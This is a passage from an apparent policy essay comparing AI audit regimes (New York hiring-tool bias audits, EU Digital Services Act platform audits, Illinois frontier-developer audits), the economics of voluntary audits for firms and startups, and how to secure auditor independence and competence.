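The auditors had a reason to be cautious. Solarova and colleagues report that the first audits followed ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, and that when a rule is vague, accountants normally rely on management's account of how it applied the rule. This method suits a company that wants assurance about its own statements much better than it suits a regulator, because the audited company helps set the criteria it is judged by. The Commission could help by publishing more of the definitions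 itself instead of leaving EY and KPMG to invent rival ones.

Facebook and Instagram are an example of how an auditor without a benchmark can miss a problem. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Both did, but campaigners complained that the setting was "non-sticky", meaning that it didn't last. The auditor, EY, raised no objection, and Holznagel suspects this was because it had never worked out that the choice had to be effective.

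EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no opinion or assurance about algorithms in general, including their design and how the company runs and monitors them. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. The omission is striking because recommender systems were one of the main reasons for auditing platforms. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documentation to check that they matched the published description of the main ranking factors, but this doesn't show what the system recommends to a 14-year-old.

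Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. They cite research in which TikTok explained a recommended video with "You commented on similar videos". This explanation appeared on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. A few test accounts would have exposed the error, which an auditor who only confirmed that TikTok displays explanations would have missed. Small choices about the accounts and the length of a session can, however, change the result of a simulation.

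Auditors also left out provisions for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook because the Commission was investigating the company and might hold contrary evidence. KPMG skipped six for TikTok. Holznagel finds no basis in the Act for these omissions, and the duties a regulator is investigating are surely among those readers most want an auditor to examine.

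FTI Consulting, which audited X, went further under the same rules. It assessed how well X had handled risks to society, even though the Commission was investigating the same issue, and found no evidence of robust and effective risk assessments. It also used readability tests to decide whether X's terms were in clear language. X was the only platform to get a negative opinion on its risk duties in the first round, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Four others got no opinion because they were under investigation. Without a common benchmark, it's impossible to tell from the reports how far X did worse because its auditor was stricter and how far because it complied less.

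The same uncertainty affects the improvement between the two years. Negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, which KPMG's magazine treats as progress in compliance. That may be right, but platforms could also have adopted definitions that were easier to meet. Four of the platforms were also new in 2025, so the two years' figures cover different sets of platforms.

### Enforcement, criteria and who has to be audited

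Missing criteria can't be the main reason the two laws differed in how many audits were published. New York had the more precise measure but few published audits, while the EU had vague duties but an almost complete set of reports. Criteria did affect how useful the audits were, since a reader of a DSA report often can't tell whether "positive" means that a platform met the law or met its own reading of it.

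It would be natural to credit enforcement for the EU's numbers. The Commission had sent the platforms 58 formal requests for information and opened 15 investigations by the time of KPMG's analysis. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million. New York's department, by contrast, found a single problem in 32 companies. But the fine on X was for its advertising records and its verification badges, not for a missing or poor audit, and most of the first reports came out a year before it. Fear of a fine may have been enough, though several other differences between the laws could also explain the result:

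| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a company is covered | The employer | The European Commission |
| Companies involved | Any employer or agency in the city that uses a covered tool | 23 very large platforms and search engines in 2025 |
| Highest fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Where the reports are | Scattered over employers' websites | On the websites of a short, public list of companies |
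| Effect of publishing a bad result | Possible evidence in a discrimination case | Recommended changes and possibly an investigation |

The first row may matter most. The Commission has a list of every company that owes an audit, so anyone could see in December 2025 that Temu's was missing. Nobody has such a list for New York, and an inspector would have to investigate an employer's hiring process to find out whether it needed an audit. Wright and colleagues recommend covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers would then have much less say in whether they need an audit.

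Size is another plausible explanation. Google and Meta can afford audits that run to hundreds of pages, and they deal with the Commission constantly. A New York employer with 150 staff may never have heard of Local Law 144. But size can't explain everything. Fortune 500 companies could also afford a bias audit, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of them.

New York is also an imperfect test of what happens when criteria are clear, because the law sets no pass mark. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 can't use the audit to prove that its tool is acceptable, but an opponent can use the figure against it. More employers might have published their audits if the law had set a minimum ratio and given some legal protection to those that met it. The lack of a pass mark may therefore have kept the number of published audits down by making publication risky, even though auditors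 had something to measure.

Changes under way in both places should give better evidence than a comparison between them. In New York the law has stayed the same while the department has gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner. If someone repeated the Cornell search in 2027 with the same 391 employers and found 60 audits instead of 18, enforcement would be the obvious explanation. If the number barely changed despite many inspections, the law's definition of a covered tool would be a more likely explanation for the low count.

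In the EU the criteria are changing instead. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Under these, platforms should not rely on a user's stated age alone and should turn off location tracking for children by default. The guidelines aren't binding, but auditors can use them as benchmarks from the 2025–2026 audits onwards. If criteria mainly determine what results mean, the number of reports should stay about the same while their conclusions on children become more specific, and perhaps more negative. Stricter enforcement over the same period will make it harder to attribute any changes to the criteria.

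### Illinois and the frontier developers

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law covers any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, such a company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. It must also hire an independent auditor to check each year whether it has complied with the law.

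The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Few employers in New York could be certain that the law there applied to them, but a developer should know its own revenue and roughly how much computing power it used, which determine whether the Illinois law covers it. Illinois will also have a list of large frontier developers, because they must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency from January 2027, a year before the audit requirement begins. The Illinois law resembles the DSA in these respects. If clear coverage of a few rich companies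 leads to audits, nearly all of these developers should have one by early 2029.

The fines are much smaller than the EU's. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and it would be trivial for the largest developers. If every company complied, that would suggest that knowing who must be audited matters more than the size of the penalty. It would not be conclusive, because some frontier developers already invite outside evaluators without being legally required to.

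Illinois leaves the audit criteria almost as open as the EU did. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name any. The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. As in any audit of a company's own commitments, a developer that sets demanding thresholds may have to explain deviations that it would not have had under lax ones.

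The Senate's version gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, although developers can restrict note-taking and make them read on the premises. An auditor with that access could at least describe how demanding each framework is, as FTI did when it explained its tests of X's terms, but the law doesn't clearly require it. If the first reports contain only a finding of substantial compliance, readers will have little idea which developer is more careful.

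Congress could override Illinois's audit law before the first audit is due. The state passed it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers.

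## Why companies and startups seldom ask for an audit

The law does not require audits of most AI products, so the companies that make or use them decide whether to have one. A good report may win customers, and the auditor may find a fault before a journalist does. But the company has to pay the auditor and take staff off other work, the audit may delay a release, and a rejected applicant's lawyer may later ask to see the report.

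### The sum a company has to do

Take an invented company that sells a hiring tool and is considering an audit for $60,000. It thinks it has a 70% chance of a clean report, which would bring in sales worth $100,000. There is a 30% chance that the auditor finds problems, which would cost the company $200,000 in repairs, lost customers and legal bills. On average the company can expect

0.7 × $100,000 − $60,000 − 0.3 × $200,000 = −$50,000

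The company would be sensible to decline the audit, even though its tool would probably pass. Now suppose its customers start to require a report, while the tool and the auditor stay the same. A clean report might then be worth $300,000, because the company couldn't sell to those customers without it, and the expected loss would become a gain of $90,000.

Other changes to the example have smaller effects:

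| Change to the example | Expected result |
|---|---|
| None | −$50,000 |
| The fee falls to $30,000 | −$20,000 |
| Problems cost $50,000 instead of $200,000 | −$5,000 |
| The company is 95% sure of a clean report | +$25,000 |
| Buyers require a report, so a clean one is worth $300,000 | +$90,000 |

Even a free audit would be worth only $10,000 to this company. With other figures, the fee could determine whether a company asks for an audit, especially if it is a startup, but here the fee matters less than how much the company would gain from a clean report or lose from a bad one.

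A company that is 95% sure of its tool should buy the audit anyway. If every confident company did so, buyers could treat a missing report as a bad sign, and less confident companies would have to get audited too. This hasn't happened with AI, probably because audit reports are so rare that buyers can't infer anything from a missing one.

The table also leaves out what may happen if the company skips the audit. A 30% chance of findings means a 30% chance that the tool already has a fault. Suppose one faulty tool in ten eventually leads to a $1 million settlement that an audit would have prevented. Skipping the audit then costs $30,000 on average (0.3 × 0.1 × $1 million), so auditing is only $20,000 worse than not auditing. If three faulty tools in ten led to a settlement, auditing would be $40,000 better. Companies would therefore have more reason to buy voluntary audits if regulators and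 courts caught more discrimination. At present, much of the harm falls on applicants who never learn why they were rejected, and the company can ignore that harm when deciding whether to audit.

### Reports that buyers can't compare

A clean report may bring in so little because customers don't know what it means. Suppose one vendor pays $60,000 for an auditor who recalculates every impact ratio from applicants' records, and a competitor pays $15,000 for one who reads the documentation. Both auditors report that they found no significant bias. An employer who can't tell the reports apart will pay no more for the first tool than for the second, so the first vendor has good reason to save $45,000 next year by hiring the cheaper auditor. As more vendors do this, the reports become less informative, and employers have less reason to pay for them.

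Morley and colleagues attributed the low uptake in their survey (6%) partly to auditors' lack of a clear standard. An auditor can still agree on criteria with a single client, as the audits of pymetrics and AstraZeneca showed, but that client's customers will find it much harder to compare the result with those of other companies.

Auditors' own accounts suggest that audits were nearly impossible to compare in the early 2020s. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022) identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work. It drew on 152 responses to an anonymous survey, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit, and on interviews with ten leaders in the field. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardised framework and set of tools. Of the 43 auditors asked for a link to their audit process, seven linked to some documentation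 and four to results. Several said that confidentiality agreements with clients prevented them from sharing more.

An auditor's reputation can partly make up for the lack of a standard. Every person named "best in class" by more than one respondent had published at least one audit. But a human resources manager choosing a hiring tool has probably never heard of any of them.

Some people see ESG reporting, in which companies report on their environmental and social record, as a model for AI. The investor Kai-Fu Lee cited it when he suggested that internal audits may be "better than regulations". *Outsider Oversight* argues that ESG in many ways weakens the case for such audits. ESG covers so many subjects that two favourable reports may have little in common, and "ethical AI" has the same problem.

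### What auditors hear from clients

The auditors in the field scan said the two biggest barriers were that potential clients didn't want an audit and that audits cost too much. Several interviewees attributed the reluctance to lawyers. Liz O'Sullivan, who heads the auditing firm Parity, described legal teams who think they have some protection as long as they don't know how much their models discriminate. An internal auditor at a social media company had met people who didn't want to examine their data because they would find a problem and have to fix it.

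Not knowing about a problem protects a company less than these lawyers hope, because an American employer can be liable for a tool that disadvantages a group even if nobody measured the disparity. But a company that skips the audit has no audit report to hand over in a lawsuit.

Companies that do commission an audit may not act on it. Of the auditors whom Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed, 80% had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems by a set time. A company that ignores the findings loses most of the value of an audit, which is early warning of problems, and it now has a document showing that it knew about them.

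Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez asked more directly about motives in *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*. They approached 100 people who carry out or coordinate AI ethics audits and interviewed 34 between April and August 2022. The interviewees worked for 23 organisations in seven countries, and 18 of those organisations audited other companies rather than themselves.

Most interviewees said clients sought audits because of regulation, above all the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft at the time. Reputation was the next most common motive, often after a public outcry. Interviewees agreed less on whether investors, boards or growing public concern played a major role. Sometimes the decision depended on one or two senior leaders who believed in the work.

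A law that is still years away gives companies little reason to pay for an audit now. One auditor predicted that companies "will not feel the heat for several years", and had seen them make little effort to comply even with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Another complained that companies talked about AI ethics without setting aside a budget for it, and blamed the lack of well-defined rules.

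Many clients also had too little to show an auditor. "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits," one practitioner said, because they had no AI governance to examine. Some couldn't find their own data or the people who had decided on a model's trade-offs. Such a company would have to build an inventory of its models and start keeping records before the audit could begin, and this preparation might cost more than the audit fee.

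Both research teams spoke mostly to people who do audits. These auditors know why their clients came or hesitated, but not why other companies never asked for an audit. They would also gain from compulsory audits, which gives them a reason to blame low demand on weak regulation. Companies that asked for a quote and then turned it down would provide better evidence.

In the 2021 survey of people who build AI by Morley and colleagues, 43% of the 54 respondents thought that designing AI ethically improves consumer trust, but profit came last among the benefits they saw. Seventeen respondents thought ethical design costs more, and 14 of them also thought it increases trust. Interviewees struggled to justify the expense without a clear return. Some companies have accepted the expense, since pymetrics, HireVue and AstraZeneca all paid for audits that no law required. Morley and colleagues therefore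 go too far when they conclude that no company in a competitive market can afford to bear such costs alone, but this may well be true of companies whose customers don't care about ethical design.

*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found that about 80% of the product managers it surveyed, who work with generative AI, had adopted at least one practice for using it responsibly. They mostly chose things they could do alone and cheaply, such as a gut check of a language model's output. An outside audit needs other people's time and funding from a budget that someone else controls.

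### What startups will and won't do

Digital Catapult, the British innovation agency, offered startups something like an ethical audit, but it was free and gave no verdict. Each startup in its AI programme had a consultation with two members of an ethics committee, who worked through questions about risks, data and the business model. The programme also offered one-day workshops and a year-long "deep dive". According to Digital Catapult's *Lessons in practical AI ethics* (2020), more than 35 startups had been through a consultation by April 2020, two had completed a deep dive and six more were doing one.

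The agency avoided calling this an audit. It told startups that nobody would judge them or remove them from the programme, and its advisers thought this made the conversations more candid. By the agency's own account, startups were enthusiastic, and workshop participants often asked for more time with the committee. Because the consultation was part of joining the programme, their enthusiasm doesn't show how many would have sought one out. But it fits the earlier example, in which removing the fee and the harm from a bad report makes an audit much more attractive to a company.

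Startups also frequently asked for a checklist. Digital Catapult refused, arguing that ethics is not about doing the minimum to get a stamp of approval. That is a fair point, but a startup could show customers something like a stamped checklist. Some of the startups hoped that ethical practices would give them a competitive advantage, and customers probably couldn't have recognised those practices without some outside confirmation.

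Some startups have given up business, data or staff because of their ethical AI principles. In *Ethical AI development*, Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI startups around the world between January and March 2021 and received 225 responses, a response rate of 6%. Their main analysis covers the 160 startups they could match with enough other data, which had 36 employees on average. Of the 160, 58% had a set of ethical AI principles. Because of those principles, 23% had turned down business, 21% had dropped training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. The survey's closest question to one about audits was whether startups had sought expert advice on ethics, and about 35% had.

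Startups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, after adjusting for size and location. Those that had experience complying with the GDPR were 24 points more likely. Startups with a large partner were also 23 points more likely to have turned down business on principle. Bessen and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and large companies may prefer partners that already have principles. Founders who care about ethics may also have been more willing to answer the survey. Still, the results suggest that a powerful business partner may influence startups' ethical practices about as much as a law does. In the conference version, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (2022), startups with an ethics policy were also more likely to seek expert advice, so startups with written principles may be more likely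 to hire an auditor.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Startups had more trouble than large technology companies getting support for it. People in small firms knew they should test their models for bias, but were too busy trying to keep their firms in business. The finding about startups comes from only six studies, and the one that the review describes in detail dates from 2021, so the finding may not apply to startups that build on today's language models.

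### The bill for a small firm and a large one

It's hard to give a typical price for an ethical audit, because auditors and clients negotiate the scope each time and often keep negotiating it during the work. Schiff and colleagues heard of audits that took a few weeks and others that took a year or more. The estimates by Brundage and colleagues start at $300,000, but these are for frontier AI developers.

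AstraZeneca's audit is a more useful comparison because Mökander and Floridi reported the time it took, about 2,000 person-hours. At 1,800 working hours per full-time employee per year, that is 3% of the annual working time of a company with 36 employees, or 22% for a team of five. For AstraZeneca, with roughly 80,000 employees, it was less than 0.002%.

A startup would need a smaller audit. If it took 400 hours at $150 an hour, the fee would be $60,000, as in the earlier example. For a startup that spends $1 million a year, that is 6% of its budget, or about three weeks of spending. For a company that spends $1 billion a year, it is 0.006% of the budget, and the manager who approves it may never have to justify it.

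Small firms have some advantages in preparing for an audit. In a team of five, everyone probably knows where the training data came from, whereas AstraZeneca had no inventory of its AI systems and some of its staff didn't know the company's rules existed. For a startup, the staff time may therefore be less of a burden than the fee.

### Products that outrun their reports

The example also assumes that a clean report stays useful long enough to bring in $300,000 of sales. Suppose those sales would come evenly over a year, but the company replaces its model after three months and customers then ignore the report. A clean report now brings in only $75,000, and the expected gain of $90,000 becomes an expected loss of $67,500, even though buyers still require a report.

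This is a particular problem for startups, which may change their whole product several times before they find one that sells. One auditor told Schiff and colleagues that several systems the firm had audited were no longer in use. When the firm went back to a system, it often couldn't rely on the metrics it had developed the year before.

Cheaper follow-up audits would help. If the auditor could check three later versions for $10,000 each, and all of them passed, the company could again expect to gain at least $60,000. Such rechecks require a first report detailed enough for the auditor to tell which tests to repeat. A startup that expects frequent changes should therefore ask for the price of a recheck before it agrees to the first audit.

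### Customers, investors, insurers and public buyers

Customers can create demand for audits most directly, because they can refuse to buy. Emre Kazim of the auditing firm Holistic AI told Tech Monitor that large and medium-sized companies often ask for the firm's opinion before they buy an AI system. Kazim sells this service, but Deng and colleagues also found that teams put more effort into responsible AI once customers showed a concrete interest. In studies from 2024 and 2025, for instance, work on explaining a system's decisions gained support inside companies when customers asked for it. Leading firms were also adding responsible AI criteria to their purchasing rules. But a supplier may be able to meet such criteria by filling in a questionnaire, so they don't necessarily lead to an audit.

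A customer's audit requirement works best if other customers accept the same report. A vendor with 20 customers could then spread a $60,000 audit fee across them, at $3,000 each. If every customer insisted on its own auditor and criteria, the vendor might have to pay for 20 audits, and small vendors would probably stop bidding. Shared criteria become more valuable to vendors as more customers ask for reports.

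The evidence on investors is mixed. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) reports on a survey with 376 responses from AI startups, a response rate of 8%. Having an ethics policy was not associated with more funding, but sacrifices such as dropping training data or turning down business were associated with more follow-on funding from venture capital firms. One explanation is that investors learn little from a policy, which anyone can write, while a sacrifice shows them that the founders take ethics seriously. Another is that successful startups may be better able to make sacrifices. If the first explanation is right, a demanding audit might also impress investors, but the survey didn't measure audits.

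Investors have already put money into auditing firms. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. Those investors could help their auditing firms by requiring the other startups they fund to be audited, but this would give them a conflict of interest.

Several of the people Morley and colleagues interviewed suggested that AI companies should have to insure themselves against ethical harms, and one imagined a future in which no company could operate without this insurance. Insurers would then want evidence that a product was safe, as they do for medical devices. Morley and colleagues did not assess whether this was feasible, but they included insurance against algorithmic harms among the steps governments could take before passing broader laws.

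Suppose an insurer expects $40,000 a year in claims from an unaudited hiring tool and $15,000 from an audited one. It could offer a discount of up to $25,000 for the audited tool. That would only halve the company's original expected loss of $50,000, so insurance alone might not be enough. The insurer would also need to know how claims differ between audited and unaudited tools, which is hard to learn while few tools have been audited. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, both certifies AI agents and provides insurance for them. This puts it in a good position to collect the information, and it should be among the first to notice if certified agents cause as many claims as uncertified ones.

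Public buyers could have a large effect because one authority may sign hundreds of contracts and can require an audit in all of them. It could also publish the reports for other buyers to use. However, only large companies might bid, since a small one could pay for an audit and then lose the contract. An authority could avoid this by choosing a supplier first and making the contract conditional on a satisfactory audit. It could also pay the auditor's fee, which would cost taxpayers money but let the authority set the audit's scope.

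### Relief for small firms

Several laws already set lighter requirements for small companies. The audit duties in Illinois and under the EU's DSA apply only to very large developers and platforms. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to reduce their fees for small companies and lets those companies submit simpler technical documentation. But most startups that sell hiring tools won't benefit from the lower fees, because the Act lets them assess their own products instead of paying a notified body to do it.

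The objection to exempting small companies from audits is that a company's size is a poor guide to how many people its product can harm. A startup with ten employees might sell a hiring tool to five large employers that each receive 100,000 applications a year. The tool would then process half a million applications a year without any outsider having examined it. The company's small size would not protect those applicants, and a young company may have had less time to find its mistakes.

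A better threshold would depend on how many people a product affects and how much is at stake for them. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 53% of respondents wanted compulsory audits only for high-stakes systems, while 42% wanted them for all AI systems. A threshold based on stakes would exempt a spam filter, whoever made it, but cover the ten-person company's hiring tool.

The company would still need help with the cost. In the original example, a subsidy for half the fee left an expected loss of $20,000. If the law also gave the company time to repair faults before it faced a fine, and this reduced the cost of findings from $200,000 to $50,000, the company could expect to gain $25,000. Applicants should keep their right to compensation during this grace period, or the people the tool had already harmed would in effect be paying for the company's relief. Because the company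 would still owe that compensation, the cost of findings might fall by less, and the subsidy would then have to be larger.

### Whether demand will come with time

Companies may seldom ask for ethical audits only because the field is young. Mökander wrote in his review that the theory and practice of AI auditing had only recently begun to mature. A new service needs time to train people and find customers. If that is the only reason, demand should grow without much help from laws or buyers.

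Responsible AI has matured quickly in other respects. Deng and colleagues report that before 2022 few practitioners were familiar with software for measuring fairness, whereas studies since 2023 show companies using it and adapting it to their needs. Some companies have also introduced mandatory checklists and internal audits. But the outsiders companies most commonly involve are users, subject experts and the contractors who label data, not auditors. The absence of auditors may partly reflect what researchers chose to study, but it suggests that companies can become much more experienced with AI ethics without hiring one.

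SOC 2 reports, which cover companies' security controls, caught on faster than ethical audits of AI. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced SOC 2 in about 2011, and within roughly a decade business customers were routinely asking software companies for a report before handing over their data, though no general law required it. Researchers proposed audits of online algorithms in 2014, so that idea has had almost as long to spread. But SOC 2 had a head start, because accountants had been writing similar reports since the early 1990s and customers were used to asking for them.

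Financial audits are an even better test because Britain made them compulsory in 1844, dropped the requirement for most companies in 1856 and restored it in 1900. Many companies kept paying auditors between 1856 and 1900 because shareholders wanted someone to check the directors who managed their money. In the United States, too, many listed companies had audits before any federal law required them. Costanza-Chock and colleagues cite three American financial laws, from 1933, 2002 and 2010, as precedents for laws on AI audits. Congress passed each one after a crash or scandal had shown investors that the existing checks weren't good enough. The law therefore extended and tightened checks that investors already wanted.

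By the 1990s, companies were using business ethics audits to check whether their staff followed a code of conduct. But Schiff and colleagues note that internal auditors often carry out these audits and that companies often keep the results private. Even after several decades, no market like the one for financial audits has developed.

The difference seems to be who is at risk. A shareholder who distrusts the accounts can sell the shares, and a business that distrusts a software company's security can withhold its data. With a hiring tool, the employer chooses the product but the applicants bear most of the harm. Employers have some reason to care, since they can face discrimination claims and may lose good candidates, but an applicant who distrusts the tool can only decide not to apply.

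## Who may audit, and who checks the auditors

A company that commissions an ethical audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and hopes for a good result. Anyone who relies on the report therefore has to judge both the auditor's independence and competence. An independent auditor has nothing important to gain or lose from the result, and the audited company can't control the conclusion. A competent auditor knows how to reach the right conclusion from the evidence. People often have one quality without the other. A vendor's own statistician may know exactly how to test a hiring tool, but she could lose a promotion if the result is bad. A retired judge with no ties to the vendor might not notice that a selection rate comes from only 50 applicants.

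The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) treats independence as a matter of degree. That makes sense, since an auditor can be free of one pressure but subject to others.

Other industries have tried many ways to relieve these pressures. In *Outsider Oversight*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health care and other fields, and collected research on which arrangements work. They warn that an outside audit may be no better than an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor can examine, and has few duties after the audit. They acknowledge that their survey is selective. Most of the evidence concerns cars, factories, kitchens and company accounts, so applying it to AI takes some judgement.

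### Choosing and paying the auditor

A company that can choose its auditor can get a lenient audit even if every auditor is honest. Suppose 100 hiring tools each have a serious fault. Half of the available auditors would find the fault 80% of the time, and the other, more lenient half would find it 20% of the time. If a regulator assigned auditors at random, they would find about 50 of the faults. If every vendor chose a lenient auditor, they would find about 20.

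Studies that Raji and colleagues reviewed found that car owners seem to choose lenient emissions inspectors when they can, and are much less likely to return to a station that has failed their cars. Researchers have found similar patterns among credit rating agencies, supply chain auditors and accountants.

The best evidence for a remedy comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The audits were more accurate when auditors received their fees from a common fund instead of from the factories they inspected. The economists who ran the trial also assigned auditors at random and had some of the readings rechecked, so the fund may not explain all of the improvement. A regulator who wanted the same improvement would be wise to adopt all three measures.

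Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body could choose AI auditors, or that a central fund could pay them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to handle both accreditation and funding, because AI safety claims still rely on tests by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Small auditors have the most to gain from such a fund. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate. An auditor with five equal clients loses 20% of its income when one leaves, compared with 1% for an auditor with 100.

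Auditors paid from a central fund might try to please whoever distributes the money, and a random draw could assign a chatbot specialist to examine software that reads medical scans. The fund could avoid such mismatches by drawing only from auditors qualified for that kind of product, but it would need a way to tell who is qualified.

### Scope, access and the last edit

Even an auditor whom the client can't dismiss may see only what the client wants to show. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which controlled the scope of ORCAA's audit. ORCAA reviewed the documentation of one assessment and did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue also made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the report. Another company, pymetrics, helped frame its auditors' questions. Raji and colleagues think this compromised the auditors' independence,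 and they are right, although the published list of questions at least lets readers notice what is missing.

Raji and colleagues found that auditors in the other fields they surveyed always have some access to confidential information. An inspector can enter a nursing home and read its records, and a financial auditor can examine a company's accounts. AI companies often treat access as a favour, which Raji and colleagues consider the most serious weakness of AI auditing. They reject trade secrecy as an excuse for refusing access. NIST, for example, tests face recognition software through a custom connection that lets companies run their models without handing them over.

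Advance notice can also affect what auditors find. A study of 205 hospitals in England found that patients rated them cleaner during periods when inspections took place. Unannounced visits to nursing homes gave inspectors better information about the quality of care, though announced visits may be better for finding organisational problems. An AI auditor could use both methods. To check how a hiring tool treats applicants, the auditor could submit test applications through an ordinary customer's account without telling the vendor when. An appointment would work better for checking how the vendor approves new models, because the right staff and documents need to be available.

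Managers can also distort an audit by choosing whom the auditor meets. One analysis of PwC's monitoring work found that the audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviewees. Auditors of AI products can reduce this risk by picking their own interviewees from a full staff list.

Finally, the client may be able to edit the report. A company has good reasons to see a draft, since it may spot a factual error or a detail that would help an attacker, but it might also remove embarrassing findings. Raji and colleagues propose a register that would hold every audit report, with summaries available to the public or to approved applicants. A regulator with the full report could compare it with the summary. The register would also make it harder for a client to withhold an unfavourable audit entirely, as some New York employers seem to have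 done.

### Buying advice from the auditor

Before the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. Many people believe Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. An AI auditor could easily face the same conflict of interest. If a firm earns $60,000 a year from auditing a client's hiring tool and $600,000 from advising the client on AI, it risks losing both fees if its audit is harsh.

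Several of the studies in *Outsider Oversight* support this concern. Financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services from them later. Emissions testing stations with more to sell to motorists were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But the effect may depend on the type of work. One study found that the prospect of selling other services lowered the quality of audits required by law, but not of independent expert reports for takeover targets.

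An auditor that also advises its client creates a second problem, even when little money is involved, because it may have to judge its own work. Desai, whose firm sells AI assurance, gives the example of an evaluator who helped design the safety controls under review. She recommends that assessors disclose commercial relationships before they begin and have their work reviewed independently. Disclosure is probably not enough, because an employer who learns that the auditor also designed the vendor's bias controls has reason to be suspicious but still doesn't know whether the controls work. A ban on selling audits and advice to the same client would be simpler, and the evidence from accounting and car testing supports one.

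Auditors can also become too friendly with a client. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. The evidence is mixed on whether changing auditors regularly helps, because an auditor who knows a company well is also better at finding its mistakes. A new firm would have to spend part of its first audit learning how the company is organised. As a compromise, American law lets the accounting firm stay on for financial audits but requires it to replace the partner in charge.

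### Who is competent

Food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, according to research cited by Raji and colleagues. They had a written code to work from, and food storage is easier to inspect than a neural network. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Supply chain auditors with more training also found significantly more violations.

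The case for formal licences is much weaker. *Outsider Oversight* cites studies of accountants, dentists and teachers, most of which found that stricter licensing made no difference to average quality. There is also substantial evidence that licensing reduces the number of people who can offer a service. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional organisation. They also want accreditation to be open to public interest groups, law firms and journalists, since academics may neglect questions that matter to the people affected but wouldn't make a novel paper.

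Few individuals know everything an AI audit requires. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Being good at one job doesn't qualify someone for the other. A fairness audit of a hiring tool would also need someone who understands employment law, so it may be better to accredit teams than individuals.

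### Supervising the auditors

American law largely left the accounting profession to supervise itself until Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Research in *Outsider Oversight* found that the board's inspections improved the quality of audits, partly because weaker auditors left the market. Auditors the board could not inspect, typically those of foreign companies, did worse work than those it could inspect.

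The US Food and Drug Administration may also withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor certifies a food supplier that investigators later link to an outbreak of disease. An AI regulator could similarly penalize an auditor who gives a clean report to a tool that turns out to discriminate. It would have to distinguish careless auditors from unlucky ones, because even a thorough audit of a sample will sometimes miss a fault.

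Publishing audit results has a more uneven record. In one study, food businesses complied better with safety rules when inspectors' findings had to be public, but other studies of similar schemes found no effect. Restaurant grades became inflated, and grading took up time that inspectors could have spent on serious hazards. In accounting, the oversight board keeps certain criticisms of a firm private if the firm corrects the problem within 12 months, which gives the firm a strong incentive to act quickly.

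*Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that every established assurance profession built up its checks over time, usually in response to failures and crises. AI already has a few, such as ISO/IEC 42006, which covers firms that certify AI management systems. That standard doesn't cover most people who call themselves AI auditors, and nobody inspects their work.

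### What the UK found lacking

The UK government's 2025 roadmap tried to improve the market before a crisis. It identified four problems:

- Quality: customers couldn't tell good assurance from bad. Qualifications for AI assurance existed, but no accredited organisation issued any of them. The roadmap also cited a finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.
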